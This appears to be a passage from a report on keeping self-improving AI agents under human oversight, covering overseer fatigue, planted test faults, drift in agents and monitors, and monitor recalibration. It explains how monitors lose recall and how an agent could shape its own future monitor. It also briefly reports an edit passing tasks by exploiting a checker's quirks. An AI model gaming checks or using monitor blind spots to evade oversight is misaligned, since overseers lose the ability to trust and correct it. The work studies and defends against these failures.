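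Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study records what people said they did and doesn't measure how many faults they missed. Instead of taking shortcuts, one developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. The study is good evidence that some capable people take shortcuts when they oversee agents, but it doesn't show how common this is.

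Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that current agents make human oversight worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more text than people can follow and keep asking for approval, so people begin to approve without looking closely. Agents also do the work that would have kept people skilled enough to judge it.

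Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could in turn affect how the agent is trained. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired people approve confident summaries, training will favour confident summaries. Something similar could happen to a self-improving agent whose overseer decides which versions to keep. A monitor that reads the underlying records would give some protection, unless its developers also trained it on how satisfied the overseer was with its reports.

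Mitchell and colleagues do not expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that people have to follow and authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say these would not solve the problem because using them takes judgement, which they expect to decline.

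The argument is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support its slogan. Much of that evidence is self-reported or concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who only oversee it. The Norwegian trial is also a reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. A separate monitor removes one cause of the decline, since the overseer does not have to approve every step.

### Testing the remedies

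Jain and colleagues' results support showing the evidence before the verdict. The sample report on version 41 lists the finding first. It would be better to begin with the changed lines and the log entry, and to show the finding, severity and confidence after the overseer has written down a view. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This order takes longer, and it can't hide everything, because an overseer who gets a call at night already knows that the monitor rated the fault serious.

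The best way to present a report may change as the overseer gains experience. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing people evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. An operator should therefore repeat the test every few months with the actual overseer.

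Planted test cases are a good way to measure how carefully overseers review the reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of accept and reject decisions cannot distinguish a careful review from a rubber stamp. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes planting synthetic attacks in a security centre's traffic and scoring how accurately the analysts report them. The experiment compared two set-ups, one of which showed analysts fewer irrelevant alerts.

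The operator needs to plant convincing false reports as well as reports of real faults, because an overseer who accepts every report would score perfectly on the real faults alone. The false reports test for automation bias, and the real ones test for alarm fatigue. Planting faulty edits with no report tests whether the overseer can find faults without help. One planted case a week would add 15 cases to the 65 reports in the example of 1,000 edits. If the overseer handled 12 of the 15 correctly, the overseer's true success rate could still be anywhere from about 50% to 95%, so the test would reveal a serious problem but not a slight decline.

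Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. This is a fair objection to planting false reports often or secretly. Telling the overseer that some cases are tests, and revealing the answers soon afterwards, should help.

The evidence for adding a second reader is stronger. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, the average person was right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. When people had evidence to look at, taking the majority verdict raised accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%. These majorities came from several people who worked separately. Two readers who disagree have no majority, but the reports they disagree on are the ones that need another look. The second reader has to decide before seeing the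 first one's answer, or anchoring will remove much of the benefit.

The case for limiting the number of reports per day is mostly indirect. When a monitor raises thousands of alarms, an overseer cannot check them all promptly, so somebody has to choose among them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend watching high-risk uses more closely than the rest. Reports of faults that could do irreversible harm should be exempt from any limit, and the daily summary should state how many reports nobody read.

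Jain and colleagues' experiment suggests another way to choose which cases people review. An AI fact-checker judged the sentences on which it was confident, and people judged the other 280 of 1,918. Together they were right 89.3% of the time, or 91.3% when people saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers measured confidence by running the fact-checker 50 times and counting how often it gave the same verdict. This method might produce more useful confidence figures for a monitor that nearly always gives extreme scores, as those in METR's test did, but it would take much more computation.

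Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The equivalent here would be for the overseer to regularly read some edits without the monitor's verdict. If the overseer reads a tenth of the 935 unflagged edits, or about six a week, the chance of coming across at least one of the four missed faults is only about 34%, and the overseer might not recognise it. The main reason to read them is to stay familiar with the agent's code. Researchers have not shown that six edits a week would be enough, but the precaution takes little effort.

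### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
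- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, the article also normally requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

None of these duties apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company's internal coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, even if it rewrites itself.

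Where Article 14 does apply, awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent overreliance. Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places that the fact-checker could be wrong, but participants still relied on it too much. Mitchell and colleagues criticize rules of this kind more broadly for listing what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can. A company could test its overseers by giving them a few false reports and counting how many they accept.

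## Drift: when the agent changes and the monitor does not keep up

Drift is gradual change that weakens oversight although no single step looks serious. It can occur in the agent, the monitor or the organisation's rules. An overseer who handles reports well in March may have a different agent, a different monitor and looser rules to work with by September.

| What drifts | Example | What would reveal it |
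|---|---|---|
| The agent | Ten new versions in a row each do slightly worse than the last | Running the current version and a fixed earlier one on the same tasks |
| The monitor | A rule about large edits stops catching faults because the agent now makes small ones | Giving the monitor recent edits with known faults |
| The rules | Staff grant the agent fifty exceptions, each for a good reason | Comparing today's permissions with last year's |

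### Small losses that add up

Suppose a check compares each new version of an agent with the one before it and flags any drop in score of more than 3%. If ten versions in a row each lose 2%, they all pass, but the tenth scores about 18% below the original (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). A check against the original version with the same limit would flag the second new version, which already scores about 4% lower.

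A fixed baseline also makes it easier to tell a loss from bad luck. Suppose the agent starts out solving 80% of 400 test tasks, and the first loss takes it to 78.4%. The gap between two versions' scores typically varies by about 2.8 points by chance, so nobody could be confident that this loss was real. Even a borderline detection would take about 5,000 tasks. After ten losses the score is 65.4%, and chance would almost never produce a gap of nearly 15 points from the baseline.

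The baseline has to be a version of the agent that still runs, not just a table of old scores. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to test and operate such agents, Jarmak (2026) points out that test environments change too, for instance when an outside service changes its behavior. If the baseline scored 80% last year and today's agent scores 70%, the agent may have got worse or the test may have got harder. Rerunning at least some of the tasks with the baseline shows which. If the baseline now fails as well, Jarmak would accept no new version until someone has found the cause.

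### The sixth reminder

A system that edits its own scaffold has drifted in much this way. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model reads the logs of an agent's work, plans a change to the scaffold, writes it, and then reviews it in the role of "Critic". An ordinary program then decides whether to accept the new version. Among other rules, the new version must not fail any task that the system has already solved.

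In one test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to follow a set of rules in telecoms conversations. Over five rounds, the system accepted five edits that each added a reminder. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. In the next round, the Critic noted that all five edits had been of the same kind. It approved a sixth anyway, because its predictions about which tasks each edit would fix had mostly come true and the system had recorded no regressions. Compliance fell to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the system had found the cause and replaced the accumulated reminders.

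The researchers blame the way they scored tasks. The agent gets two attempts at each task, which counts as solved if either succeeds. If an edit cuts the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 70%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99% to 91%. Most weakened tasks therefore still count as solved. This explains how damage could build up unnoticed, but it doesn't fully explain how the sixth edit passed, since a 14-point drop means many tasks went from solved to failed.

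Comparing the agent with its starting score would not have given an early warning here. Before the sixth edit, the agent still scored five points above its initial 89.5%, so it looked improved. Comparing it with the best version so far would have shown a 5.3-point loss in time to warn the overseer. An overseer should probably ask for both comparisons.

The same paper also reports a slower decline, closer to the ten small losses. On 103 questions from GAIA, a test that requires several steps of research, an agent running on GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% in round 4, no better than at the start. By round 15 it scored 49.5%. The average loss was 2.2 points a round, while chance could move any one score by 8.5 points in either direction. Comparing each version with the one before it would therefore have shown very little, whereas comparing round 15 with the baseline showed a 24-point drop. When the system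 could keep several specialised versions, so that an edit for one kind of task could not affect the others, the score reached 87.4% and did not decline.

These losses occurred on the tasks that the system was practising on. Skills that nobody tests could decline further.

Drift can also raise the score. In another run on GAIA, an edit raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but the logs later showed that some of the newly solved tasks had passed only because of regularities in how the checker read answers. The system's planning stage detected this and restricted the tool responsible within two rounds. An overseer who followed only the score would have seen an improvement. The comparison with a baseline should therefore include behaviour that the loop doesn't reward, such as refusing harmful requests, which one coding agent did much less often as it learned to fix bugs.

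### Whether a self-improving system notices its own failures

HarnessX could correct itself because it was still working on tasks with known answers. In ordinary use there is often no score, and something has to notice that the work has gone wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether agents build this ability into the programs they improve. The experiment, published in November 2026, worked as follows:

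1. An AI agent wrote a program for a task and improved it over several rounds, keeping a new version only if it did the task better. For many of the programs, its instructions also told it to write checks that would raise an alarm if something the program relied on stopped being true.
2. The researchers froze the program and ran it without the agent.
3. They changed something in the program's environment, after making sure that the task could still be done. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote nearly all the changes.
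4. If the program kept less than half of its earlier score, they counted a failure and recorded whether the checks had raised an alarm.
5. They called the agent back, without telling it what had changed, and measured whether it could repair the program.

This case is simpler than SICA because the agent improves a program, not itself. However, the loop rewards task results but not reliable checks, which is also a weakness of SICA's utility formula.

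The main agent was Codex running on GPT-6.1 Sol. The table compares its checks with two simple detectors outside the program. The first raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual number. The second is a statistical monitor that learns the normal range of the recorded data from 20 ordinary runs.

| Task | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by counting successes | Missed by the statistical monitor |
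|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Adjusting an online service's capacity | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Compiling a daily report from several apps | 89% | Not possible | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The Craftax row is based on only eight failures. The statistical monitor is useless on Craftax because it also raises an alarm on 68% of normal days.

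One program for the game Seaquest used a sensible check that missed a total failure. The player steers a submarine and rescues divers, and the program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one. The check then had nothing to test, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

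Once called, Codex fixed 69 of the 77 failures its checks had missed in Seaquest and all 92 in the capacity and report tasks. In replays of ten-day Seaquest runs in which the environment changed before the fourth day, a failing program that nobody repaired achieved 35% of its normal results over the ten days. This rose to 46% when the program's own checks could call Codex back, and to 81% with the statistical monitor. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added only about one percentage point to the 46%.

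The most encouraging result came from adding a paragraph to the instructions, which told the agent that only a broken check would call it back. With new programs, the share of failures Codex missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the report task. Every Seaquest program now checked that rescues kept happening. But three open models given the same paragraph in the report task still missed 84% to 100% of failures. Cao and colleagues had predicted in writing that Codex's misses would persist, and report that they were wrong.

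The result for Codex suggests that self-improving agents often don't watch themselves because nobody clearly asked them to, rather than because they can't. The study's main limits also support this explanation. The researchers never tested a loop that selects versions partly by how well they detect failures, and they had few independent programs outside Seaquest. When they accounted for the particular programs and changes they used, the miss rate could have been as low as 40% in Seaquest and 8% in Kangaroo.

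When the researchers gave Codex unlabelled records to read afterwards, it concluded that the environment had changed in all 120 failing Seaquest episodes and in none of the unchanged ones. It judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failing episodes and in 9% of those with a harmless change. This task is close to an AI monitor's job, so the results lend some support to using a separate monitor. In the first three tasks, by contrast, the statistical monitor raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where something had changed but the program still worked. A self-improving agent changes constantly, so a monitor that reports every change would soon exhaust the overseer.

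The diver example also suggests adding to the monitor's daily summary how often each check had something to judge. When the researchers raised an alarm only if a check failed unusually often, they missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. Also counting how often each check passed reduced that to 15%.

### Twenty tests at a 5% error rate

Comparing every version with a baseline means running a great many tests, and each can go wrong by chance. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of declaring a useless edit an improvement. Over 20 useless edits, the chance of at least one such error is

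1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

An agent that attempts self-edits as often as Hope does would complete 20 tests in just over two days. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that tests each version for a decline; in that case, the errors are false alarms.

If the operator knows there will be 20 tests, running each at an error rate of 0.25% keeps the total chance of an error at or below 5%. But nobody knows how many edits a self-improving agent will attempt. Even a single test will also err more often than its stated rate if someone looks at the results after every task and stops as soon as they look good.

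*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JPMorgan Chase, describes a system called SEA that addresses both problems. It uses "anytime-valid" tests, which keep their stated error rate however often someone looks at the results. It also holds all self-modifications to one error budget, δ₀, and gives the k-th test the share

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

These shares add up to the total budget, δ₀, even if the tests never end. If δ₀ is 5%, the first test can have an error probability of about 3.1%, the second 0.6%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0007%. The researchers note that a more obvious formula, with 2 in place of 3.39, would exceed the budget by 69%.

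The hundredth test is more than 4,000 times as strict as the first, but an ordinary statistical test would need just under four times as many tasks to detect the same improvement equally often. An agent with plenty of test tasks could meet that requirement for a long time.

When the system considers an edit to its scaffold, it runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit changes the data used to judge the agent. If the result is too low, it keeps the old version. It records each decision in a certificate, which contains the verdict, the amount of error budget used and the measurements behind both. A monitor could read these certificates and check whether the total used stays within the budget.

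Even with valid certificates, the agent could lose performance over many edits or become less safe. SEA compares each new version with the previous one and accepts an edit if the cautious estimate is no worse than a small permitted loss. If the permitted loss were two points, ten edits could lower the agent's reward by 20 points without a single statistical error. The error budget limits mistaken verdicts but not losses that the rule allows, so SEA would also need to compare each version with a fixed baseline. The certificates also cover only task reward, so an edit that solves more problems but weakens a permission check could receive a valid one.

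The guarantee is also incomplete. Most of the published work behind its statistical methods assumes that the data come from outside the system. In SEA, the agent proposes the edits and influences the data. The researchers conjecture that the guarantees still hold in this case, but this has not been proved. Their correction for the agent's influence relies on knowing how strongly an edit can shift the data.

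The reported results do not test the gate for scaffold edits either, because the researchers left it out of that system when it took too long to run. In single runs, SEA's other methods raised the number of software problems solved from 24 to 28 of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. A company that wants results could also find it hard to keep such a slow gate switched on.

### A monitor tuned to an older agent

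An unchanged monitor can lose recall even if the agent never learns its verdicts. Suppose an operator notices that the faults in an agent's early versions nearly always come in large edits, and tells the monitor to closely examine any edit of more than 100 lines. Later versions write tidier code and split their work into small edits. By version 50, the rule that worked well for version 5 applies to almost no edits.

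The number of reports may not reveal that a monitor has started missing more faults. The invented monitor that read 1,000 edits flagged 65, with 16 real faults and 49 false alarms. If its recall fell from 80% to 40% and nothing else changed, it would flag 57. A count of this size typically varies by about eight by chance, so the drop would give an overseer no reason to suspect that the monitor now catches half as many faults.

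A monitor can also become outdated suddenly. Carlucci and colleagues explain that when a company replaces the model inside an agent, the agent's behaviour changes at once, while the monitor's thresholds still fit the old model. They single out new models that staff can use internally before anyone has finished testing them or adapted the monitor. Each time an agent retrains its own weights, it makes a small replacement of this kind.

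The monitor's standard of what is normal can also shift. A monitor judges an edit partly by comparing it with the surrounding code, tests and documentation, and the agent writes more of this material with each accepted edit. If the agent habitually leaves input checks out of its tools, then after a few hundred edits most tools will lack them, and the next one without them will look normal. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent's biases can enter the tests meant to catch them in this way. The agent doesn't need access to the monitor for this to happen, whereas in SICA it could edit the overseeing code directly. A sensible precaution is to keep the tests and coding standards that people wrote before the first self-edit in a place where the agent can't change them, and have the monitor use those.

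### Upgrading the monitor

A monitor that stays the same falls behind as the agent becomes more capable, and METR's early work suggests that it will then miss more. The most convenient replacement is the agent's own latest model, which is capable and already familiar with the code. But that model would have the same faults as the agent, including any carelessness about permissions picked up through self-training.

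This kind of upgrade also undermines the condition that the agent cannot modify the monitor. The agent has no permission to edit the monitor, but if it trains its successor and that successor becomes the next monitor, the agent has helped to build the new monitor.

Taking upgrades from another developer avoids most of this, although models from different companies still share some errors. The overseer can also keep the old monitor running beside the new one. The old one is weaker, but people have measured its faults, and none of the agent's later changes have affected it.

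Before relying on a new monitor, the operator should run both on the same records for a while and have people read the cases where they disagree. The overall rate of agreement is a poor guide. Jarmak gives an example in which two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. If they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

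κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.44 is only moderate. Because most edits have no faults, two monitors can agree on nearly all edits and still flag quite different ones.

Running both monitors on old and new records also helps distinguish changes in the agent from changes in the monitor. The figures below are invented and show the share of sessions flagged.

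| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records of the baseline agent | 5% | 8% |
| Records of the current agent | 7% | 11% |

About half of the rise in the flag rate, from 5% last year to 11% this year, comes from the new monitor, which flags 8% of the unchanged old records. The rest probably reflects the agent, since both monitors flag its newer records more often. An overseer who compared only the 5% and the 11% would think that suspicious behaviour had more than doubled. People would still have to read some flagged sessions to learn whether the new monitor finds more real faults or only raises more false alarms.

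### Checks on the monitor

Jarmak treats an AI reviewer as a measuring instrument that needs recalibration whenever its model, its instructions or the kind of material it reads changes. By that standard, the monitor of a self-improving agent needs recalibration fairly often. Three checks cover most of this recalibration.

The operator needs to plant enough faults to estimate the monitor's recall reliably. If 20 of every 1,000 edits are clearly faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one would change the estimated recall by 50 percentage points. With 40 faulty edits, one miss changes it by only 2.5 points. Jarmak recommends matched pairs of cases that are identical except for one real defect. For example, both edits might add the same tool, but only one limits which files the tool can open. If the monitor passes both, it has missed the defect, and if it flags both,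 it is probably reacting to something else. The pairs should come from recent versions of the agent, because a monitor may still catch the kinds of faults version 5 made but miss newer ones.

People should regularly read a sample of records that includes ordinary cases the monitor passed as well as flagged and borderline ones. If they read only the cases where the monitor disagrees with a person or another automatic check, they will miss those where the monitor and the other checkers all made the same mistake. Planted faults cannot replace this reading, because they test only for problems that somebody has already thought of.

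The sample report on version 41 gives the monitor's version and the date of its instructions. Every stored verdict should also include the threshold and the evidence needed to repeat the judgement. A model's name isn't enough to identify the monitor, because a supplier can change the model without renaming it.

The studies behind this advice mostly tested AI judges on ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often a monitor of a self-improving agent would need recalibrating. A reasonable rule is to repeat the planted-fault test after every change to the agent's weights or the monitor's model, and otherwise at fixed intervals. The operator should keep a separate set of faults that nobody uses to adjust the monitor. If the operator tunes and tests the monitor on the same 40 faults, its score on them will improve faster than its recall on other faults.

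### How the rules loosen

A company can weaken its own oversight while the agent and the monitor work exactly as intended. This is one of the main findings of the hazard analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, a team from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, together with two independent researchers. The team used three established methods:

- **STECA** treats a company's published safety documents as a plan and looks for missing parts, such as a task that nobody is responsible for.
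- **STPA** maps who controls what and asks how each control could fail, for instance because an order to stop the agent arrives too late.
- **FRAM** asks how ordinary variation in people's work could combine into a dangerous situation although no single part has failed.

The findings about drift come from FRAM. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. The review requirements stay the same while the number of changes to review grows. After a model upgrade, nobody updates the agent's standing instructions. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures (productivity, alarm fatigue and growing trust in the agent), so the safeguards tend to weaken together.

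When several safeguards loosen at once, the share of faults that gets past all of them grows quickly, because independent miss rates multiply. If three safeguards each miss 10% of faults independently, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If each loosens until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get past, which is eight times as many even though each miss rate only doubled. If the safeguards also begin to miss the same faults, even more get past.

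Removing a rule because it has never caught anything is often a mistake, because the problem it guards against may be rare. Suppose that problem happens about once every two years. Even a rule that works perfectly has about a 78% chance of catching nothing in six months, so half a year without a catch is almost no evidence about whether the rule is useful. Planting a fault that the rule should catch is a much better test. Removing some rules is still justified when they raise many false alarms. A rule that never raises an alarm takes almost no effort to keep, but one that raises ten false alarms a week, at ten minutes each, takes up more than 80 hours a year that the overseer could spend on better reports.

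Exceptions accumulate partly because people judge them one at a time. Code reviewers look at individual changes, not their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published documents describe how companies enforce permissions and restrictions, but not who keeps the underlying policies up to date. An exception that someone granted to version 12 of a self-improving agent for a single job may still apply to version 400, which may be able to do far more with it.

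Giving each exception an expiry date would help. If staff grant two exceptions a week and none expire, 104 will be in force after a year. If each expires after 30 days, about nine will be in force at any time, few enough for one person to review in an afternoon.

The analysis identifies hazards without showing that they have occurred. FRAM is a method for observing people at work, but the researchers had only public documents, which describe how the work is supposed to happen. They say other analysts could reasonably have listed different hazards, and they do not rank theirs by likelihood or severity. They used language models to suggest some of the candidate hazards. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the analysis does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to the safeguards.

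Companies could check for this drift with figures they probably already have. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the share of activity the monitor covers, the time from an alert to a response, and the number of changes the agent produces compared with what reviewers can handle. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so they suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence. Companies should compare the figures, like the agent's scores, with a fixed starting point as well as with last month's. If response time grows by 5% every month, each report will look much like the one before, but after a year responses will take about 80% longer.
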